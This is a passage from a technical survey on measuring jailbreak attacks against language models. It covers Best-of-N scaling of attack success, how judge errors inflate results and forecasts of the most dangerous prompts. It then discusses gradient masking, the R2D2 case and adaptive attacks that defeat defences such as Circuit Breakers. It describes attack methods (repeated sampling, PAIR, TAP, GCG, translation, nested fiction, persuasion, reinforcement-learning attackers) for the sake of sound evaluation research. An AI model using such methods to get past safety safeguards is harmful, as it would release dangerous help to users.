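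Biroli disputes both the fixed exponent and the meaning of the crossover to exponential behaviour. In this account, −log p is normally distributed across requests, so p is log-normal. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted mean and standard deviation of −log p are 4.40 and 1.76, which puts p at 1.2% for the median request, 0.21% for a request one standard deviation harder, and 0.036% for a request two standard deviations harder.

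Very hard requests are rarer in a log-normal distribution than in any power-law distribution. The exponent therefore keeps rising as N grows, although more slowly when the requests differ more in difficulty. Biroli tested this with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests and found that the exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to more than 2 at N between 100 and 1,000, without leveling off.

Under the Beta account, the exponent also starts low (about 0.14 at N = 2 with α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example), so the low starting value does not count against it. The exponent's continued rise is better evidence.

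Biroli also fitted both distributions to the smaller experiment described earlier (300 responses to each of 100 altered versions of every request) and used the fits to forecast the results of the 10,000 attempts. For N above 100, the log-normal forecast of the share of unbroken requests was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the Beta forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and almost 2 on the larger one. The log-normal forecast also did better with a stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit.

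The choice between the two forecasts can make little practical difference. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate until about N = 300, when ASR had already passed 99.9%. After that, a twofold error in the remaining failures would change ASR by less than 0.1 points. The choice of distribution matters much more for a model that still resists half the requests at N = 10,000, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise inside the model.

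Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the hardest request in the test set. If that request's p is above zero, it accounts for nearly all the remaining failures once N is well above 1/p, and the chance of failing on a single request falls exponentially with N. Any finite test set without unbreakable requests will therefore eventually produce an exponential curve, even if much harder requests exist outside it. When Biroli recalculated the results for random subsets of the 400 requests, larger subsets followed the log-normal curve for longer before becoming exponential.

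This convincingly explains Biroli's own data, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. They found the crossover when they strengthened the attack, which would raise p for the hardest request in the test set. That would move the crossover to a smaller N under either explanation.

A fourth possibility is that attacks can never succeed on some requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually work on any request, as a power law implies. Feng and colleagues extend their model to include a share π of requests with p = 0, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. ASR then levels off at 1 − π. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran also fit a curve that levels off, but they measure effort by the computation used, so that they can compare sampling with methods that refine their prompts.

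| Assumption about the hardest requests | What happens at large N | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Their share shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold drop in p | ASR approaches 100% with a fixed exponent | Feng and colleagues |
| Their share shrinks by a growing factor | ASR approaches 100% with a rising exponent | Biroli |
| None has p below some minimum above zero | Failures fall exponentially | Halder and colleagues, for strong attacks |
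| Some have p = 0 | ASR levels off below 100% | Feng and colleagues' extension |

### What data would settle the dispute?

These accounts differ over how many requests have an extremely small p, and current test sets contain too few such requests to estimate how common they are. The table below uses Biroli's log-normal fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an invented power law that matches it in the first two rows.

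| Requests with p below | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 0.31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.003% |

In a set of 400 requests, the power law predicts about five with p below 1 in 10,000, and the log-normal predicts about one. A tester who found three could not confidently choose between the two distributions. With 10,000 requests, the predictions would be about 130 and 31, which are easy to tell apart. But identifying those requests would take well over 10,000 attempts at each of the hardest ones, and the tester would have to continue after the first success to measure p properly. Concentrating attempts on the hardest requests, as Kazdan and colleagues do, would reduce the total number of attempts needed.

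It would also help to test the crossover on a larger set of requests from the same source, with the same attack, target and judge. If Biroli is right, the larger set will contain harder requests, and the curve will become exponential at a larger N. If p has a true minimum, the crossover will stop moving once the set includes requests close to that minimum.

The judge has to be extremely accurate for either test to work. If it wrongly marks 1 refusal in 1,000 as a jailbreak, every request will seem to have a p of at least 0.001. The measured curve will then become exponential after a few thousand attempts, even if some requests are unbreakable. In Biroli's results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the crossover came at about N = 100 with a lenient judge, while the fit for a stricter judge put it at about N = 20,000.

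### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

ASR@N at large N depends on the requests with the smallest p. A developer may instead want to know about the prompts with the largest p. If users will send a model a million different prompts, even one that reliably produces dangerous instructions is a serious problem, and a test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this worst case from a small sample. For each prompt they measure p, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, predicts that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score will fall roughly in a straight line. The method has three steps:

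1. Measure p for every prompt in the sample and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each of those scores.
3. Extend the line to the score that only 1 prompt in n should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts.

In one study, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and researchers measured the probability that Claude models would respond to them with a particular harmful sentence. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that accurate.

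Jones and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues call the simpler method log-normal, but its failure is little evidence against Biroli's account. They assume that −log p itself is log-normal, while Biroli assumes that −log p follows a bell curve, and the two methods forecast opposite ends of the distribution.

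Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one will is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, using the estimated top of the distribution and the rest of the sample.

Most of these experiments relied on log-probabilities, which give the chance that a model produces a specific sentence without repeated sampling. The team also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that needed only the model's text output. They sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a key word that useful instructions would contain. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time.

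Forecasts based on ten prompts can vary a good deal depending on the sample. The method also assumes future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones, and an attacker who studies the model's responses and writes better prompts would break that assumption. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so their accuracy for the billions a popular model receives is unknown.

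## What counts as an attempt, and what counts as a success?

ASR@N is meaningful only if the N attempts differ and the judge can recognise a harmful answer. A larger N makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because one false positive in N attempts is enough to count a request as jailbroken.

### How repetition magnifies a judge's mistakes

A judge can mark a safe response as a jailbreak (a false positive) or a jailbreak as safe (a false negative). Suppose every response from the target is safe and the judge wrongly flags a share f of them. If these errors are independent, the probability that the judge flags at least one of N responses to a request is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>.

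| False positives per response | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A judge that is wrong on 1% of safe responses would give an ASR@100 of about 63% to a model that never gave a harmful answer. To keep that false score below 5%, the judge's error rate could be at most about 1 in 2,000 at N = 100, or 1 in 200,000 at N = 10,000.

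False negatives usually do less damage than false positives. If the judge misses half of all jailbreaks at random, the attack needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same score. More attempts don't help, though, if the judge always misses a certain kind of answer.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that mistakes are independent. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example and call it an illustration, not a measurement. If a target repeats one stock refusal, the judge scores the same text each time and will probably be always right or always wrong.

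Real data show that the effect can still be large. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues graded the same 310,000 responses with two judges. GPT-5 mini decided whether each response completed the harmful task. WildGuard, a safety classifier, also reads the prompt and can flag a response that merely echoes a harmful request. These results come from standard Best-of-N attacks, with 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests:

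| Target and defence | Responses flagged: GPT-5 mini | Responses flagged: WildGuard | ASR@100: GPT-5 mini | ASR@100: WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE | 0.03% | 0.12% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with SemanticSmooth | 3.7% | 16.5% | 67% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B with SemanticSmooth | 1.9% | 18.2% | 41% | 99% |

(SAGE tells the target to assess a request before answering it. SemanticSmooth tries several paraphrases of the request and takes a majority vote.)

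In the first row, WildGuard flagged 12 of 10,000 responses and GPT-5 mini flagged 3. Each flag fell on a different request, so WildGuard's nine extra flags added nine points to ASR@100. The 58-point gap in the last row is the largest in the study. Zhang and colleagues say it arises because SemanticSmooth tends to restate the request, and WildGuard labels those restatements harmful.

### How often are judges wrong?

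Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges for PAIR against human experts. Three experts labelled 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal-phrase rule used with GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% |
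| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT, a small older model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often but wrongly flagged 16% of the safe responses. Chao and colleagues say that Llama Guard, their final choice, had the lowest false positive rate of the six, but BERT's was lower, at 4% compared with 7%. The sample had only about 50 safe responses, so that difference is one or two mistakes.

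PAIR scored 0% on Claude 2.1, so Llama Guard graded about 9,000 of that model's responses without flagging any. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7% of safe responses regardless of type, PAIR's 90 queries per request would have produced at least one false success on almost every request. Its error rate on plain refusals must therefore be far below 7%. A false positive rate measured on one mix of responses can be badly wrong for another, so a tester needs the rate for the responses that the test produces.

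Newer judges are better, but they still make far more than 1 error in 2,000. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, running five of them on the same language model to make the comparison fairer. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. Its false positive rates were 5.8% on a set of 400 responses that included refusals and 3.9% on a set of 330 that did not.

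The JADES team also built the first of those sets, which might have favoured JADES, but it did best on the other team's set too. On that set, the JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of the responses correctly, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were jailbreaks. Just 73 of the 330 responses were jailbreaks, so even a modest error rate on the other 257 produced many false alarms.

In a harsher test, reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran several attacks on four open models and kept only the responses that one judge had flagged. People then labelled 6,642 of them. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges often did little better than guessing. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests.

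The title overstates the result for judges in general, because the sample excluded every response the first judge had found safe, including most plain refusals. But the doubtful cases that remain determine ASR@N, since a request counts as jailbroken only if the judge flagged at least one response to it.

The team also multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed, to estimate how much false positives inflate published results. In one comparison, this adjustment moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts, which gives the judge many chances to flag a response by mistake, even though the attack doesn't try to fool it.

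The team recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps most if people read the responses, because with enough attempts a judge will flag several from a perfectly safe model too. Requiring three flags in 100 attempts would cut the false score in the 1% example from 63% to 8%, but it would also miss requests on which the attack truly succeeded only once or twice. Adding more judges helps less, because on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

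### Grading how useful an answer is

A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague answer and a detailed one alike. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, instead score how much a response would help someone who wanted to do harm. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

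score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal sets "refused" to 1, which makes the score 0. An answer with ratings of 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. To turn these scores into an attack success rate (ASR), the tester must choose a cutoff.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and other judges with human scores for 1,361 responses. The middle column below shows each judge's average score minus the human average, with responses scored from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of jailbreak methods used against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

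| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's original scoring prompt | +0.152 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.012 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching greatly exaggerated success, and it tended to rank worse jailbreaks above better ones. Souly and colleagues suggest that many jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. They tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, so willingness could not affect the results. The jailbreaks that most often got past refusals on other models tended to lower both the quality of this model's answers and GPT-4o's score on a harmless multiple-choice exam.

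One attack consists of translating requests into Scots Gaelic. An earlier team reported 43% success with it on GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they got mostly vague or incoherent answers.

Repeated attempts can inflate graded scores too. No single jailbreak averaged above 0.74 on any of the three safety-trained models that Souly and colleagues tested, but taking the highest score among 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the averages to between 0.95 and 0.99. Much of that gain may be real, since different jailbreaks can work for different requests. But choosing the highest score also favours responses that the judge happened to overrate.

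### Eight attacks and three ways to grade them

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the 50-request subset of AdvBench. They evaluated the responses in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts a success if any response contains none of the listed refusal phrases.
- A classifier trained on human preferences grades one response, which a separate scorer has chosen.
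- Qwen3-30B scores every response with the StrongREJECT instructions and counts a success if the highest score is above 0.5.

Averages over the three target models show how much the choice matters.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88% | 15% | 23% |
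| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| No attack | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranked first among the attacks when keyword matching scored the responses, at 96.0%, and last when Qwen3-30B scored them, at 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a complete success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no harmful help.

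The classifier counted none of the DeepInception responses as successes, while Qwen3-30B counted 37%, so Qwen3-30B is not simply a stricter judge. Without human labels for these responses, nobody can tell which was more accurate. The persuasion attack ranked first under Qwen3-30B, but this result also needs caution because the same model wrote the persuasive prompts and could favour responses to prompts in its own style.

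Part of the difference comes from how each procedure chooses among several responses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared a method in which a separate scorer picks one response for the judge to grade with one in which the judge both picks and grades. With the same responses and the same judge, the second method can never give a lower success rate, because it counts a success if the judge flags any of the responses. Two tests with the same judge and the same N can therefore measure different things.

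In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama-2-7B 100 times at temperature 0.8. The success rate was 0% under all three procedures after a single attempt, but after 100 attempts it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

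If Qwen3-30B graded all 100 responses independently, a false positive rate of only 0.7% would give a perfectly safe model a score of 50%. The team's informal estimate of 42% suggests that most of the successes were real. However, Luo and Han found a success rate of only 9% on Llama 2 after 80 plain repeats. They used different requests and a different evaluation procedure, so the true effect of repetition on this model is unclear.

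Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of each attack's attempts. All four results come from Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

| Attack | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (one response) | 66% (five responses) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

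Rewriting leads by 32 points in the first test, and DeepInception leads by 50 in the second. The change to rewriting reduced both the number of responses and the number of separate starting points, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But losing four of the five searches could account for almost the whole fall in rewriting's success rate. If five independent searches each had a 16% chance of success, at least one would succeed 58% of the time, which is close to the measured 64%.

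### When 100 attempts are one attempt repeated

Zhang and colleagues found a different fault in their own experiments, which tested repeated sampling with a published method of disguising requests. The method always turned a given request into the same prompt, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 100 attempts at each request were therefore the same attempt repeated, apart from tiny numerical noise from the software that ran the model.

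The team discovered the fault by counting the different prompts for each request and finding one instead of 100. Reading the responses would not have revealed it, because each was a genuine response from the model. They checked 95 stored sets of results and found the fault in 6 of the 18 from the affected round and in some from three earlier rounds. They set the temperature to 1 and reran the whole set of experiments.

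Zhang and colleagues recommend checking for the fault by counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by N, and reporting the median over all requests. The result is 1 if all 100 responses are different and 0.01 if all are identical. After the correction, their main results scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

A low score is harmless if a filter returns the same message whenever it blocks a prompt, or if the target always refuses in the same words. A high score doesn't prove that the test is good, since 100 rewordings of one refusal would also score high. But the score takes almost no effort to compute, and a low score that neither explanation fits means that ASR@N is not measuring repeated attempts.

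A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much this fault can affect results. With the same fixed prompts, the attack succeeded on 59 of 100 requests against Llama-3.1-8B with the SAGE defence at temperature 1, but on only 16 at temperature 0. Without a defence, the number fell from 96 to 83. Temperature also affects how readily a model complies, so not all of the drop comes from repeating the same attempt. The larger drop with SAGE makes sense because the target model classifies the request as harmful or not, and at temperature 1 it samples a new classification on each attempt.

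An attempt can also be a new test of the target model but not of a filter in front of it. When LlamaGuard-3 screened the same prompt 100 times for each request, it blocked every attempt on 86 requests and passed every attempt on 10. Repeating the prompt therefore tested the filter little more than once per request, although it tested the model up to 100 times. When the wording changed each time, as in ordinary Best-of-N, at least one prompt got past the filter on 53 requests, even though the filter passed only 2.6% of the altered prompts, compared with 13.2% of the fixed ones.

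### How many of the answers were usable?

Zhang and colleagues also graded the successful responses to their disguised requests by severity. The lowest grade was for answers with no real substance, the middle grade for partial answers, and the highest for actionable answers, which gave specific details someone could use. They then recalculated how many of the 100 requests the attack had succeeded on, counting only actionable answers as successes.

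| Target with SAGE | Any success in 100 attempts | At least one actionable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, only 12% of the 469 successful responses were actionable, while 53% had no substance. Some of those without substance just restated the request, which the team instructed its human labellers to count as safe. So part of the drop from 67 to 24 comes from correcting false positives, and the rest comes from harmful answers that were too vague to use.

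GPT-5 mini assigned the severity grades and had also decided which responses were successes. Its agreement with human labels was moderately good, with a kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). But one person labelled all 100 responses in that check, and the responses came from other models, without repeated sampling. The fall in every row is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

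### Stopping 99.8% of attempts

The same attack shows how misleading a per-attempt rate can be even when the attempts are real. Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE with a LlamaGuard-3 filter on Gemma-2-9B.

| Defence | Attempts stopped | Successful attempts out of 10,000 | Requests broken out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 23 | 12 |
| LlamaGuard-3 filter | 95.6% | 444 | 10 |

The attack succeeded 19 times as often per attempt against the filter as against SAGE, but its successes against the filter came from just ten requests, with about 44 on each. The 23 successes against SAGE came from 12 requests, with about two on each.

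The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show that SAGE protects fewer requests. Counts based on so few successes are also unstable. In another pair of runs on Gemma with SAGE, the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8 when the team changed the random seed and the hardware, although the success rate per attempt barely changed.

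## What does a gradient-free attack prove when it succeeds, and when it fails?

If the attempts are genuine and the judge is right, one success proves that a jailbreak exists. A failure proves much less, because another attack might find a jailbreak that this one missed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

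An attack's ASR is therefore a lower limit on the share of requests for which some jailbreak exists. Running more attacks can raise that limit but not lower it, if the tester counts a request as broken when any attack works. Two attacks that each succeed on half the requests could together break anywhere from half to all of them.

Comparing two attacks can also reveal a fault in one of them. Suppose attack A has all the information that attack B has, plus the model's gradients, and can try every input that B can try. An attack with A's access could ignore the gradients and do what B does, so the best such attack is at least as good as B. If B finds jailbreaks that A misses, A is weaker than its access allows, and its low success rate is poor evidence of robustness. Gradient masking is one possible reason. This argument comes from research on image classifiers, where researchers used it to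 expose many defences that did not work.

### How masked gradients misled researchers

An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough that an image classifier labels it incorrectly. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly uses the gradient to change the picture in ways that increase the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower number.

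PGD needs a useful gradient. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that a gradient can be useless because it is too small, too noisy, or points in the wrong direction. A developer can mask gradients in these ways by accident. Masking also inflated CLEVER, a score that was supposed to give a lower bound on the size of the change needed to fool a model.

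Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The researchers repaired the gradient-based attacks and broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. They found three causes of masking, each with its own repair:

- Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. The researchers left the step in place but used a smooth approximation of it when they calculated the gradient.
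- Some add randomness, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. The researchers averaged over many draws.
- Some pass the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The researchers reformulated the search to avoid the chain.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, illustrates the diagnosis. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, which breaks the gradient. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack, but 67% on adversarial examples made on a different model. An attack with no access to the defended model was therefore more effective than one with full access. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation in the gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 30%. A model with similar training and no encoding scored about 50%, so the defence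 had made the classifier weaker.

They list five signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
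- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase success.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly concluded that much of the reported progress in white-box robustness was illusory.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends gradient-free attacks mainly for detecting gradient masking. It also recommends comparing attacks on each input as well as on average. Two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different images, and the images that only the gradient-free attack breaks can help explain why the other attack failed.

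The checklist also warns that defences can fool gradient-free attacks. At the time, these attacks did badly against models that behave randomly. Attacks that need the model's confidence scores can also fail if those scores are coarse. Attacks that use only the final label avoid this problem but need many more queries.

### A gradient-free attack can fail too

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a random-search attack on image classifiers, which later inspired the suffix search on language models. The attack changes the colour of a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if the model becomes less confident in the correct label relative to the alternatives. The team tested it on a handwritten-digit classifier that other researchers already knew to mask gradients. Each gradient-free attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

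| Attack | Uses the model's gradients? | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one starting point | Yes | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starting points | Yes | 36.0% |
| Square Attack | No | 2.4% |
| Bandits | No, but estimates them from queries | 32.4% |
| SimBA | No | 75.8% |
| SignHunter | No | 94.9% |

A tester who used only PGD would have concluded that the classifier could withstand attacks on at least a third of the pictures. Square Attack showed that it could withstand attacks on almost none. SignHunter, another gradient-free attack, tries only a small part of the range of permitted changes. It did far worse than PGD, so it would have given the tester no reason to doubt PGD's result. One gradient-free attack's failure to beat PGD therefore doesn't rule out gradient masking.

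There is good reason to run different kinds of attack together. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks to make AutoAttack, which counts a picture as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it with fixed settings on 49 classifiers without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported in 48 cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower in 13. Square Attack alone gave a lower figure than the designers had reported for only 17 of the 49.

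Two of these classifiers show why neither kind of attack is enough by itself.

| Robust accuracy | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' figure | 52.4% | 15.5% |
| Best gradient-based attack | 32.3% | 0.5% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% | 71.4% |
| All four attacks together | 18.5% | 0.3% |

On classifier A, the gradient-free Square Attack beat all three gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. One of the three didn't fool the classifier on any picture. On classifier B, Square Attack left accuracy at 71.4%, although the classifier had almost no robustness. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but don't present it as proof that a defence works.

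### R2D2: masked gradients or narrow training?

The best-known test of this reasoning on language models is R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. GCG succeeded on 69.4% of requests with Zephyr-7B, a closely related model, but on only 5.5% with R2D2. The comparison is inexact because Zephyr also had an extra stage of training. Other attacks succeeded against R2D2 much more often than GCG did.

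| Attack on R2D2 | ASR | Requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier |
| PAIR | 48% | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier |
| TAP | 61% | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier |
| Standard template | 8% | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 |
| Standard template, random search and self-transfer | 12% | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 |
| Template with a worked example | 90% | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 |
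| Template with a worked example, and random search | 100% | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 |

The last four results come from Andriushchenko and colleagues. The two halves of the table use different requests and judges, so comparisons within each half are safer than comparisons between them. Against R2D2, TAP succeeded about ten times as often as GCG, even though TAP used only the model's text output and GCG used its weights.

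This result fits the description of the second warning sign, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, but the argument behind that sign assumes that the white-box attack can try everything the black-box attack tries. That holds for images, where both attacks can change the picture in any way within the limit, but not for these attacks on language models. GCG leaves the request as it is and changes only a short suffix, while PAIR and TAP can rewrite the whole prompt. GCG therefore has far fewer prompts to choose from, even though it has more information. TAP's result proves that GCG's 6% badly understated R2D2's vulnerability, but doesn't establish why GCG failed.

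Gradient masking is one explanation. Gradients are also a poor guide for text even when nothing masks them, because a prompt changes by whole tokens. But that can't explain the R2D2 result by itself, because GCG had the same weakness against Zephyr-7B and still broke it on 69.4% of requests.

The third explanation is overfitting. R2D2 may have learned to resist one form of attack without becoming robust in general. Andriushchenko and colleagues favour this view. They point out that R2D2's training had taught it to refuse prompts structured as a request followed by an adversarial suffix, and they designed the worked-example template with a different structure.

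Their own results suggest that gradient masking was not the main obstacle. Random search, like GCG, changes a suffix, but it doesn't use gradients, so it should have done much better than GCG if masking were the main problem. With the standard template and self-transfer, it raised success only from four requests to six out of 50, though the same combination had reached 100% on Llama-2. Changing the form of the prompt helped far more than giving up the gradient. The template with a worked example succeeded on 90% of requests before any search.

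This evidence favours overfitting but isn't conclusive. The standard template surrounds the request with other text, so the random search didn't explore the same prompts as GCG. A better experiment would run both searches on the same prompts, with the same suffix length, judge and number of queries. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Why GCG fails | GCG on a similar undefended model | Random search on the same suffixes | Other forms of prompt |
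|---|---|---|---|
| Masked gradients | Succeeds | Succeeds much more often than GCG | May succeed |
| Gradients are a weak guide | Also struggles | Does about as well as GCG | May succeed |
| Training covered only suffix attacks | Succeeds | Also fails | Succeed |
| The model is robust | Succeeds | Also fails | Fail |

The last two rows differ only in the final column. A tester who tried only suffixes, with or without gradients, could not tell an overfitted model from a robust one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warned in 2019 that testing a model with the attack used in its training is likely to overstate its robustness, even if that attack is the strongest one known.

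Gradient-based attacks on language models sometimes work well. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench requests to test RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt. The gradient-based attack GCG succeeded 96% of the time and a gradient-free attack 98%. The two-point difference gives no reason to suspect gradient masking.

### Attacking a defence with knowledge of how it works

R2D2 was easiest to jailbreak when researchers took account of how it had been trained. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. The attacker doesn't necessarily need the weights. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences against an attacker who knows their prompts and decision rules but has no access to weights or gradients.

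A weak adaptive attack can also make a defence look robust when it isn't. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen image defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one must be carefully tuned to the defence.

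Nasr and colleagues, who include several of the same people, argue that tests of language-model defences have become worse than the image tests of a decade earlier. In their view, most designers either replay a fixed list of old attack prompts or run a standard method such as GCG or TAP on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero, with methods from four families:

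- *Gradient-based search.* They used GCG, and only against RPO.
- *Reinforcement learning.* An attacker model had five rounds to improve each attack, in 32 separate sessions per task, and training then adjusted its weights towards whatever had scored well. The attacker also received the section of each defence's paper that explained its method.
- *Evolutionary search.* Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. Each search could make up to 800 queries.
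- *Human red teaming.* More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, while the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request it tried against Circuit Breakers, whereas Best-of-N sampling had succeeded on only 52% in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. Adaptation probably explains part of that difference, but the attacker also had better information. Although the attack used no gradients from the target, its score included how likely the target was to produce the harmful text, which a tester can't see through a text-only interface.

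The prompt-injection results allow a cleaner comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. They come from up to 80 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel jobs for AI agents. In each task, the attacker tries to make the agent take an unwanted action.

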